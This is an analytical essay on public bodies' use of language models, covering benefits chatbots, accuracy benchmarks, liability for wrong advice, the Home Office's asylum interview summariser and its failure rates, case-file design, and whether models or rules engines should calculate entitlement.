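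Lauritsen and Westermann suggest a more modest combination, in which a button beside a difficult question on an ordinary form opens a chat. They also tested whether GPT-4o, now an old model, could repair 15 incomplete documents. The model's questions covered all the missing information in 14 cases. It then produced a document that met the requirements in ten cases, but in only one of the five where a template prescribed the wording. For a benefits office, this suggests using the model to look for gaps and a template for the official wording of the claim.

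The combined design with one open question at the end ("Is there anything about these three months that we should know?") seems best for the supplement. The three pay fields collect the figures the formula needs, and the open question lets the applicant mention a bonus, which the office may have to take into account under rules like Germany's for social benefits.

### How accurately chatbots answer questions

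In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of answers about public services. They used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of the British government's website, imitating the style of real questions on internet forums. They then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four models from OpenAI's ChatGPT family.

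To score an answer, software splits it into single claims, and another model checks which of these the expected answer supports. The score combines two measures:

- Precision is the number of supported claims divided by all the claims in the model's answer.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1.
- The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

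Suppose the expected answer contains ten facts, and a model makes 20 claims, of which the expected answer supports 12. Precision is 0.6, recall is 1, and the score is 0.75. The other eight claims may be false, or true but absent from the expected answer, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers are wrong.

Without example answers to imitate, the models had average scores from 0.75 to 0.87 and median scores from 0.86 to 0.96. The medians were higher because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. This spread matters more to a public body than the average does, since a person who gets a bad answer usually can't tell that it's bad. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions. Asking for shorter answers is not an easy fix, because when the researchers supplied three examples, six models gave shorter answers and five of those six scored lower.

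The benchmark has weaknesses as a guide to any particular service. A language model wrote the expected answers, and a small model that was also being tested checked the models' answers, although its judgments agreed well with human checks of 100 outputs. Newer models have since come out. Most importantly, the models answered from what they had learned in training, whereas GOV.UK Chat looks up official pages first.

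Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a chatbot that takes the public's questions about the European Union. The University of Iceland runs it with government money. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from a collection of about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs made 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

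Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the curated ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag curated articles only as outdated. Reviewers judged that the web answer addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, against 48.5% for the curated collection, which dated from 2011 to 2013. When the collection lacked the information needed, the system's response usually acknowledged this. Among answers that did address the question, the two methods showed no significant difference in factual accuracy. Telling the model which websites to prefer raised the share of citations to listed sites only from 12% to 21%.

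Benefit rules are easier to cover than a referendum debate because they usually have one official source, so an office with current guidance should get better coverage. There will still be gaps, and "I don't have enough information" is a useful answer only if it leads the citizen to someone who has it.

The American government's chatbot has had at least one outside test. Around its launch, Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other health topics and found both right and wrong answers. One physician's questions on contested topics cannot give an error rate for benefits or permits. But the test does raise a problem that linking to sources won't solve. The site promises answers only from official sources, so the chatbot can mislead people by accurately repeating an official page that is wrong.

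### What these tests leave out

In all three tests, a person asks and the software answers. In an application, the software asks the questions and records the answers, so a model could explain the supplement perfectly and still write 1,900 in the wrong field. *YIELD* (2026) calls software that draws information out of someone to pursue an institution's aims an information elicitation agent.

Dalmia and colleagues' telephone agent provides the closest evidence on applications. They recorded five Hindi speakers giving scripted answers to a 12-field enrolment form, in quiet and difficult conditions, and used the recordings to assemble 960 simulated calls. With perfect transcripts, most models captured more than 98% of the fields correctly. With real transcription, the best combination of transcription system and model captured 93.5%, which would mean about two wrong fields in every three ten-field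 forms. In the worst combination, accuracy was about 41 percentage points lower than with perfect transcripts. The model that was best at extracting single answers from clean text was not the best at completing forms, so a public body should test the whole system with its own callers' speech.

Even the 93.5% figure is weak evidence of how a system would handle the applicant's sentence, because every scripted answer was complete and well formed. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that real callers also give wrong or partial answers and correct themselves. They also marked a reply down if it repeated the caller's answer. Leaving out the repetition keeps calls short but gives callers one less chance to hear a mistake.

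A more demanding test could be modelled on *HoosierHelp* (2026), which evaluates agents that help people in Indiana find social services. Its simulated callers reveal only the facts that the agent asks for, and some contradict themselves once and clear up the contradiction only if asked. A benefits office could simulate callers who say "usually", forget to mention a second job, or give net pay instead of gross, and then count how often the final record is correct. The test should also include real applicants, because simulated callers present only the difficulties their designers thought of.

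### Who bears the loss when the advice is wrong

Einarsson and colleagues recall that New York City's chatbot for businesses told firms to break the law. A firm that follows such advice may be fined, and the rules on whether it can blame the city are much less generous than most people would expect.

*Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examines the US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, which leads taxpayers through set questions and does not use a language model. Blank and Osofsky argue that the tool presents complicated law as if it were simple, and they found some answers that were too generous to the taxpayer and others that were too strict. A taxpayer who follows an answer that is too generous still owes the tax, because the answer does not bind the agency. A statute cancels penalties that result from the agency's own wrong written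 advice, but only if the taxpayer made a specific written request, and the agency states in a disclaimer that the tool's answers don't count. A taxpayer who follows an answer that is too strict pays too much and probably never finds out. People who can afford a tax adviser are better placed in both situations.

The leading American case on wrong advice about benefits is *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond received a disability pension and asked an employee at a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. He got out-of-date information, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not oblige the government to pay money that the statute did not allow. The argument for this rule is that the legislature controls public spending, and an employee's mistake should not change the law. The same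 reasoning would probably apply to a chatbot's mistake.

A private company has no such defence. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the site more than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation, a private-law claim. Still, it is hard to see why airline customers, who can choose another company, should have better protection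 than people who must deal with the only benefits office available to them.

A state can accept more of the risk of wrong advice, as Germany does in its social law. If a person loses a benefit because a social security authority advised them wrongly, the courts can require the authority to put them in the position they would have been in with correct advice, as long as it can do so lawfully. For example, someone who missed a deadline because of wrong advice may have their late claim treated as on time. The courts developed this remedy for advice from officials, but its purpose applies equally to advice from a chatbot that an authority chose to use instead.

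Public bodies elsewhere could adopt parts of this without waiting for a court. In 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider whether to protect people from penalties if they relied on an automated tool in good faith, and that agencies tell users what they decide. If a chatbot discouraged someone from making a claim, the office could also backdate the claim. In either case, people need proof of what the chatbot wrote. Moffatt had a screenshot, but most users won't think to take one, so the service should offer a dated copy of every conversation. An office should also be careful with confirmations, because it would be unfair to blame applicants for an error if they clicked "yes" on a line that the software had worded badly.

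### People who cannot or will not use the chatbot

Conversation can open a service to people whom forms exclude. Dalmia and colleagues cite survey data showing that more than half of the women in India's poorest fifth of households cannot read, and a telephone call would suit them much better than a web page. But language models tend to perform worse for some of the same people, and Dalmia and colleagues cite research in which answer quality fell for users with weaker English and lower literacy. Their own agent ends the call if a caller repeatedly fails to give a valid answer to certain required questions, such as the name of their district. In a pilot, a health worker can still enrol the mother in person. A public benefit needs the same in-person alternative, and the software should transfer a caller who is having difficulty to a member of staff, along with the answers so far.

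Others will prefer not to use a chatbot, perhaps because they don't want to discuss their income with one. In Atlanta, according to Zhou and colleagues, the chatbot handled only 2.58% of service requests in 2024, a year after its launch. In June 2022, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, considered what a state owes people in a similar position, though the case concerned compulsory online applications for residence permits rather than chatbots. The court accepted that the government could require online applications, but only if it helped people who struggled with the website and provided another route for those who still could not apply. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

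An alternative to the chatbot can be available but much worse. If the chatbot takes a claim in ten minutes and the telephone queue lasts two hours, some people will give up, and others will use the chatbot against their better judgement. Staff should ask for the same facts as the chatbot and record them in the same fields, and the claim should count from the day the person first tried to apply. People also need to know whether they have applied. America.gov only gives information, but Oberoi reports that it already accepts voice input and uploaded PDFs, so someone who uploads three payslips could reasonably believe that they have made a claim. A public body should also count the people who abandon a conversation, by language and disability where it lawfully can, because they leave no completed form and are therefore missing from its accuracy figures.

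## Keeping original evidence available alongside AI summaries

By the end of the conversation, the benefits office has the applicant's messages and three payslips, which an official can read in a few minutes. The transcript of a British asylum interview, by contrast, can run to 50 pages or more, and a language model can summarize it in seconds. If officials then work mainly from the summary, they can miss a fact it leaves out, even though the person stated it clearly and the office still has the transcript.

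### How a summary differs from an index

Suppose the applicant wrote in the fourteenth message of the chat, "I usually get 1,450, but last month it was 1,900 with a bonus." An index would list "Income: message 14" and direct the official to the sentence. A search for "bonus" would return the sentence itself. A summary might read "The applicant earns 1,900 a month." That omits the usual figure and the bonus and presents one month's income as a regular wage, and an official who read only the summary could not tell.

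An index or a search can miss things too. An official who searches for "overtime" won't find the bonus, but whatever they do find is in the applicant's own words. A reader of the summary depends on the model for both the selection and the wording. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because an official who has only the summary has no reason to look for a bonus that isn't in it. An invented fact may look odd to someone who knows the case. For a file as short as this one, the simplest protection is not to summarise it.

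### The Home Office's pilot

The best-documented public example is the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which summarises transcripts of interviews that officials conduct with asylum claimants, often through an interpreter. Officials can also use Asylum Policy Search, a chat interface, to look up conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results of small trials of both tools.

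| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Officials with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| References to the source | None | Yes; users found information and references sufficient for 82% of queries |
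| Specialist check before use | Every summary; specialists removed 9% | None reported |

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the summariser and about 49 with it. The saving is a rough estimate because participants logged their own times and the Home Office chose the offices by availability. It also leaves out the time specialists spent checking every summary.

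Of the 26 users who replied to the survey, 77% felt that a summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (probably six people) were not fully confident in it. Some officials told interviewers that they saved little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

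The Home Office pilot tested how officials decide with summaries that a specialist has approved, so it offers no evidence about what happens when a faulty summary reaches them. The tool seemed to make no difference to the quality of decisions, as a similar proportion of sampled decisions from both groups passed the Home Office's internal quality check. But specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the ordinary way. Even if every one of the removed summaries would have led to the refusal of a genuine refugee, the comparison would have come out the same.

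Even for the approved summaries, "no difference" is a modest finding. The evaluation doesn't state how many decisions the Home Office sampled, so it could have missed a small effect. The usual standard of decisions was also low. Only 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year from April 2024, which includes the pilot, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the report of the independent inspector of borders and immigration.

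### General use and the legal objections

The evaluation recommended that the Home Office deal with the known limitations before a full rollout and evaluate both tools again afterwards. The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summariser followed in April 2026. In October the Home Office said it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The published evidence that summaries lack references comes from the pilot, so the current version may include references.

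Shortly before the summariser's rollout, three barristers set out the legal objections in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group. They start from the immigration rules, which require an official to consider every material fact about the claimant and the country. A summary can omit or distort such a fact, so an official who relies on it without checking the transcript may ignore relevant evidence or make a factual error. A claimant could challenge the decision on either ground. They add that the Home Office has a duty to make proper enquiries about a tool's accuracy and effects before relying on it.

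The barristers' other main argument concerns fairness. They believe that claimants have a right to know about the tool and to receive its summary, because claimants are well placed to correct it, according to *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a British information service on immigration law.

This is advice to a campaigning client, based on public information, not a court's ruling. The fairness argument seems the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on what any particular official did. To win on factual error, a claimant would need to show that the mistake affected the decision, which is very hard for someone who doesn't know the summary exists. The minister Anna Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell claimants that it has used AI in their case.

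### How often the summaries fail

Specialists inside the Home Office checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, counts 139 passes and 45 failures, partly from documents that the Home Office disclosed under freedom of information law. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which describes the campaign group's full 20-page report, gives the same sample size and a matching failure rate of 22%. The rate and its uncertainty work out as follows:

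- Failure rate: 45 ÷ 203 = 0.222, or about 22%
- Standard error: √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203) = 0.029
- 95% range: 0.222 ± (1.96 × 0.029), or about 16.5% to 27.9%

The range shows how far chance could have moved the result if the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random. The published accounts don't explain how the specialists chose them. If they concentrated on summaries that officials had complained about, 22% is too high an estimate for all summaries, and if they favoured short, simple interviews, it is too low. The passes and failures also add up to only 184 of the 203 summaries. If the other 19 have no result yet, the failure rate among those with a result is 24%. If all 19 failed, the failure rate across all 203 is 32%.

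Summaries that fail the first review, or that someone flags, go to a second review. Of the 56 summaries reviewed a second time, 30 failed, which is 15% of the whole sample, with a range of about 10% to 20%. Open Rights Group reports both rates. The 15% could be read as the share of confirmed failures, but at least 11 of the 56 had not failed the first review, so it's unclear how many of the 45 original failures the second reviewers agreed on.

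Both rates are above the pilot's 9%, but the two checks used different tests. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. Since the rollout, according to a Home Office explanation quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The marking form has a separate relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score there does not make a summary fail. An accurate, readable summary that leaves out why the claimant fears going home could therefore pass, unless the specialist also judged it not useful for getting to know the case. The 22% may well understate how often summaries leave out important facts.

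Open Rights Group also says specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. This comes from dividing the 203 checked summaries by about 70,000 cases handled over four months, at an average of 17,515 a month. But the number of summaries is not public. The 70,000 total is hard to reconcile with a queue that, according to Tuckett, had fallen below 50,000 cases by November 2025, unless it counts some cases more than once or includes work that needs no summary. The true share is probably higher. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, for example, specialists checked 1%.

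A random sample of 203 summaries is about equally precise whether it comes from 20,000 or 70,000, so the share sampled matters less than it appears to. The bigger change since the pilot is that officials now receive the summaries outside the sample without a specialist having checked them, whereas in 2024 specialists removed the faulty ones first. A 22% failure rate would mean about 2,200 failures in every 10,000.

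Caseworkers do not seem to be reporting many faulty summaries. The inbox where they can send complaints received seven reports in four months. People rarely use voluntary channels of this kind, so the low number doesn't show that the summaries are good, and it suggests that the Home Office can't rely on its caseworkers to report the bad ones.

### What models leave out

Other research on summaries supports the concern about omissions. The most relevant comes from medicine, where software writes notes from consultation transcripts. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) describes a study in which clinicians compared notes with transcripts sentence by sentence. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes such software. The model had invented something in 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and had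 left out relevant information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The omission rate among relevant sentences alone would be higher, because part of any consultation doesn't belong in a note.

Small error rates per sentence add up over a long document. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing invented information, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence summary contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. A tool advertised with a 1.5% error rate may therefore be similar in quality to one that a department finds produces faulty summaries a fifth of the time. Public bodies should ask what an error rate measures, including whether it is calculated per sentence or per summary.

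Peters and Chin-Yee studied a subtler kind of omission in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Models often dropped qualifications that limited a finding, so a result about the patients in one trial became a statement about patients generally. Even when asked for accuracy, GPT-4o and two other models did this in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such a generalisation. Changing "1,900 last month" to "1,900 a month" is the same type of error.

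The legal opinion for Open Rights Group cites further studies from 2024. In one, models gave too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and too little to the middle. Others found that models had difficulty with ambiguity and implied meaning in stories. These weaknesses are worrying for asylum interviews, where a frightened person may mention the most important event late or indirectly.

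All these studies tested models that are now old, and none used asylum interviews, so their error rates can't be applied to a current tool. The studies are more relevant to the Home Office than to most, because Open Rights Group identifies the Home Office's model as GPT-4o. That will probably change soon, since Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January. A newer model may well omit less, but the specialists' results from April to July won't show whether it does, so the Home Office will need a new sample.

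### If officials read everything, what is the saving?

The Home Office's main answer to its critics is that officials must read all the evidence. Alex Norris said this in the April 2026 answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, and added that quality checks cover whether the official considered every document. If officials always read everything, a bad summary would do much less harm, because they would find the facts it left out in the transcript.

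This is difficult to reconcile with the time saving, because the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reviewing transcripts. The opinion for Open Rights Group argues that an official who had to read the whole transcript to confirm the summary would hardly save any time. The barristers suspect that officials rely on the summaries to a material extent, since there would otherwise be little point in having them.

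Some of the saving has an innocent explanation. In a July 2025 survey that Tuckett reports, 73% of decision-makers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the official who conducts the interview also decides the claim. That official has already heard the evidence, so a summary may remind them of it a few weeks later and help them read the transcript faster. Officials in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. An official who takes over someone else's case did not hear the evidence, so a shorter reading time is more likely to mean that they read less.

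Their working conditions don't encourage careful reading. In the same survey, 86% of decision-makers disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% thought senior managers put quantity first. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) also reports that officials don't have to check the summary against the transcript.

National figures are also inconclusive. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. A shorter queue or a loss of staff could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tool slows officials down, but they don't show the promised saving either. A better test would record which pages officials open and for how long, give some officials summaries with a known omission, and measure how many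 notice it. Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to assume that the 23 minutes come partly from officials reading less.

### The policy-search tool

The second tool gives officials information about countries, which doesn't come from the claimant. An official asks a question in a chat window, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant notes that the Home Office publishes on each country. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that these notes are themselves summaries, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". Each round of summarising can drop a qualification, and an unusual claim is more likely than a common one to depend on a detail that was left out.

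Users in the pilot reported that the search tool gave sufficient references for most queries, although the legal opinion had assumed that, like the summariser, it gave none. An official can follow these references to the published note, and the claimant's lawyer can read the same note. An interview has no public copy, so a mistake in its summary is much harder for an outsider to find.

Quality checks on the tool have weakened. Ministers had told Parliament that specialists were still testing it after its launch, but Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the testing had stopped, according to EIN. The inspection found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. In Tuckett's survey, 95 of 252 decision-makers had used it and 38 had used other AI tools. Inspectors also found evidence of inappropriate use of ChatGPT and Copilot in interviews and decision letters, although managers said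 they had dealt with these cases. A ban on summarising tools might therefore push some officials towards software that leaves nothing in the case file.

A case from July 2026 shows why references need checking. The Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing a supposed official note that return to Morocco was safe. Betty de G. (2026) reports in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* that a senior judge found the note had probably never existed. It isn't known whether either tool was involved. Whatever produced the reference, software that rejected any citation without a link to a real document would have stopped it before the letter went out.

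### What belongs in the case file

A sound case file lets someone who has never met the official trace every fact in a decision back to the original evidence. For the supplement, it would contain the following:

| Part of the file | What the office keeps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | The full chat, any recording, the payslips as received, and the original language beside any translation | Anyone can check what the applicant wrote or showed |
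| AI summary | The exact text the official had, with its date, the model version and the instructions to the model | A reviewer can see what the official read, and the office can find other cases with the same fault |
| Source links | The message, page or recording time behind each sentence | A reader can check a sentence in seconds |
| Corrections | The applicant's comment and the official's response, both dated | The applicant's objection stays visible |
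| Facts adopted | Each figure, the evidence for it and the person who accepted it | An error has a clear starting point |
| Calculation and approval | The inputs, rule version and result, who approved it, and which documents they opened | A reviewer can separate an error of fact from an error of law or arithmetic |

The original evidence has to stay as it was when it arrived. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each file on receipt, and any later change to the file will produce a different hash. Anyone correcting a transcript should add the correction beside the old text. The version of the summary that the official used is also worth keeping, because running the model again may produce different wording.

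The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions it gives its summariser. A public body may have reasons to withhold such instructions, but it should still keep them in a form that a reviewer can obtain. If it emerged that the instructions excluded family background, for instance, the Home Office would need to find every case in which family background mattered.

#### Links from each sentence to its source

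A useful summary for the supplement would read "The applicant usually earns 1,450 and earned 1,900 last month, including a bonus", with links to message 14 and the latest payslip. Each link should open the passage with a few lines on either side, since a quotation without its context can also mislead.

Ordinary software can confirm that each link leads to a real passage and that any quoted words match it exactly, but not that the passage supports the sentence. "The applicant earns 1,900 a month" could also link to message 14 even if that message doesn't support the claim, and a busy official might take the link as proof. Specialists who sample summaries should therefore open the links and check whether each passage supports its sentence, and the office should report unsupported sentences separately from broken links.

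Links also do little to reveal omissions, because they lead only from the summary to the evidence. To find what is missing, the office has to start from the evidence. It could, for example, highlight the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the summary refers to. In a long interview that would be most of the text, so it also helps to have a list of the facts that the law makes relevant. For the supplement, the list would cover pay in each of the three months, any one-off payment and any other income. The summary would need an entry for each, even if the entry is "nothing found", and where the applicant gave two different figures it should show both.

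The office could also replace the summary with quotations under headings. The official would have more to read, and the software could still select the wrong passages, but it could no longer change the applicant's meaning by rewording it. This may be the better choice for an asylum interview, where a single word can affect whether an account seems credible.

#### The applicant's chance to correct the summary

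Illingworth points out that asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary the model makes from it. The person who gave the evidence is most likely to notice if something is missing. A benefits office can show its summary at the end of the chat, while the applicant still remembers the conversation. An asylum claimant may need more time, and an interpreter or a lawyer, to go through several pages.

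One objection is that this would cost more than the tool saves. The office can limit the cost by sending the summary only when the official is inclined to refuse the claim or award less than the applicant asked for, since an omission is most likely to hurt the applicant in those cases. This would miss errors in the applicant's favour, so specialists would still need to sample other cases. Another objection is that some people would use the opportunity to change their story. The original statement stays in the file beside the correction, and the official can ask about the difference. The office should not treat a lack of reply as agreement, since the applicant may not have understood the letter.

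Data protection law supports such a right. The UK GDPR requires public bodies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask to see it and have it corrected. A summary of someone's interview is personal data, like the transcript. These rules may help asylum claimants less than benefit claimants, because British law allows the Home Office to withhold some personal data where disclosure would prejudice immigration control. But that exception gives no obvious reason to withhold a summary of the claimant's own words.

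#### Who may open the file

Keeping more evidence creates a risk of its own. A full transcript may contain an account of torture or a diagnosis, and the names of relatives who are still in danger. A payslip can reveal sick pay or a union subscription. Access should follow from each person's task:

- The applicant and their representative can open the evidence, the summary and the corrections, except for material about other people that the law protects.
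- The official who decides can open everything that bears on the decision, and the summary should never be the only document on the screen.
- Specialists who check summaries need the transcript and the summary, but usually not the person's name or address.
- A reviewer gets the complete file, including the versions of the summary that the official saw.
- The software supplier gets only what it needs to run the model, and the contract should forbid it to train models on the material.

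The system should record who opens each document and when. This discourages staff from looking up a neighbour and gives the office evidence of whether officials go back to the transcript. The Home Office's pilot lacked that evidence. A log can show only that someone opened a page, so managers should treat it as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of careful reading. They also shouldn't use it to monitor staff minute by minute, or staff will learn to leave documents open on the screen.

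#### How long to keep it

The UK and EU versions of the GDPR set no fixed period for keeping personal data, but they require an organisation to keep it no longer than its purpose needs. The office therefore has to work out the period from what the evidence is for. If an applicant has three months to challenge an award, keeping the evidence for three months is too short, because late challenges and further appeals are possible. If the office can reclaim an overpayment six years later, the applicant will need the chat and the payslips for six years too. Otherwise the office could demand the money based on a recorded "1,900" after deleting the message that explained it. Deletion should also stop automatically when a dispute begins.

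The office can delete unused drafts of a summary sooner and have the supplier delete its copies within days. Officials can work from a version of the payslip that hides the union subscription, while the original stays in restricted storage. Recordings need particular thought because a voice reveals more about a person than a transcript does, but a recording may be the only way to settle a dispute about an interpreter's choice of word. The office should keep the original evidence at least as long as any summary made from it.

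## How entitlement is calculated, by language model or by rules engine

Once an office has settled the facts, it has to turn them into an amount. In the fictional case, the record gives the applicant's monthly income as 1,900, because the chatbot stored the latest month's pay as a regular wage. A rules engine then calculates the supplement:

- Income above the threshold: 1,900 − 1,200 = 700
- Award: 600 − (40% of 700) = 600 − 280 = 320

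The engine has applied the formula correctly, but the applicant still gets 120 a month too little, or 1,440 a year. An office designing such a service therefore has to choose both what does the calculation and where its figures come from.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, a language model reads the conversation and the payslips, works out which rules apply and writes down the award. Alternatively, the model can turn the applicant's words into recorded facts and leave the calculation to a rules engine. The most cautious design limits the model to conversation, while an official reads the payslips and types the figures into the engine.

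| Design | Source of the facts | What calculates | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates | The model | The model | A misread fact, the wrong rule or bad arithmetic |
| Model extracts, engine calculates | The model | The rules engine | A misread fact, or a rule that someone encoded wrongly |
| Model only talks | An official | The rules engine | A slip by the official, or a rule that someone encoded wrongly |

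The main attraction of letting the model calculate is that nobody has to write the law as software. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that Direct File, the US tax authority's filing program, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. If an office could give a model the statute instead, it would save most of that work.

### How well models calculate

Most of the recent tests use US income tax, which works like a benefit formula but is far longer. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that in July 2025 the best model calculated less than a third of a set of simplified tax returns correctly, although it had all the necessary information. Models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

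Han and colleagues took returns from the same benchmark in October 2026 and tried newer models in two ways. Some runs had the model fill in the return itself. In others, the model first wrote a program, with a small function for each box on the tax form. Software ran the program on sample returns that people had prepared, and the model rewrote whatever came out wrong, either box by box or by revising the program as a whole. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on returns by certified accountants that had played no part in the repairs. These are the shares of 2025 returns that came out entirely right:

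| Model | Alone | With web search | Program, first attempt | Program, repaired box by box | Program, repaired as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

The percentages fit about 50 returns in the first two columns and 40 in the others, so the comparison may not be exact, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain. The table also shows that writing a program isn't enough. Opus 5.5 did better with a web search than with its own untested program, and most of its later gain came from testing and repairing the program. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four earlier experiments in using AI to turn US benefits policy into code.

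*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two designs more directly, with models that are now a generation or more old. Each model was tested both on answering tax questions itself and on translating the cases into facts for a logic program whose rules people had written. GPT-5.2 got 73% of the amounts right by itself and 88% with the logic program. When the researchers changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases, its accuracy fell to 62% by itself but only to 85% with the program. They suspect that models had partly memorised the original test. This matters for benefits because thresholds often change every year, and the old ones may appear many times in a model's training data.

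On questions without numbers, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, GPT-5.2 did better without the logic program, scoring 86% by itself and 80% with the program. Since people had written the rules, most of the wrong amounts that remained must have come from misread facts, the same kind of error as the 1,900.

A system can also decline to answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) combined a language model with a logic engine and estimated what its mistakes would cost in real tax penalties. According to Kordjamshidi and colleagues' summary of the results, GPT-5 answering directly was right in 76% of cases and wrong in 24%. With verified rules and the option to decline, it was right in 50% and wrong in 2%. A benefits office could reasonably prefer the second result, because it could pass the remaining 48% to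 officials.

Two tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, suggest that arithmetic is no longer the main difficulty. In *Tax Agent Bench*, from September 2026, nearly every model scored higher on calculation than on the five other kinds of corporate tax work tested, and the best calculation score was 87.97%. That score includes partial credit, though, and no model got even half of all the questions completely right. *Public Benefits Bench* covers guidance on US food aid, not the calculation of awards, and the best model scored 76.93% in October. In an earlier round, accuracy dropped when several rules interacted. Letting models ask follow-up questions raised scores by about 24.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for web search.

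All this weakens the case against letting models calculate entitlement, though more for simple benefits than for complicated ones. Given the right income, a current model would almost certainly get the supplement right, because the formula has only three fixed numbers. On something as long as a tax return, the best models working alone still make at least one mistake in a third or more of cases. That share has been falling quickly, so an office shouldn't choose a rules engine for its accuracy alone.

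### Repeatability and the rule behind the figure

Accuracy is the share of results that are right. Repeatability means that the same facts always give the same result, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee it. A model that gets 95% of awards right might fail on the same 5% of claims every time, or on a different 5% each time it runs. In the second case, two applicants in identical circumstances could get different awards. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. An office can turn that randomness down, but an update from the supplier may still change the results. A rules engine gives the same result for the same facts until someone changes the rules, so it also repeats its mistakes for everyone they affect.

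An office must also be able to show which rule it applied. A rules engine can store a decision trace, which lists the facts, rules and steps that produced the result, and the office can build its reasons from that trace. For example, DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a tax-filing benchmark from Columbia University, contains 3,142 rules, each of which ties one field on a form to an official source. An accountant checked every rule against its source. Running the rules produces a completed return and the path from the taxpayer's facts to each figure.

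A model can also write out its working, but this is more generated text and may not match how the model arrived at the number. DAPLab's results also show that a correct total can hide mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome in 81.8% of cases, but no model got all the key fields right in more than 64.0%, so in at least 17.8% of cases Fable 5.1 had the right outcome and at least one wrong field. The same mistake could give the applicant the wrong amount next year.

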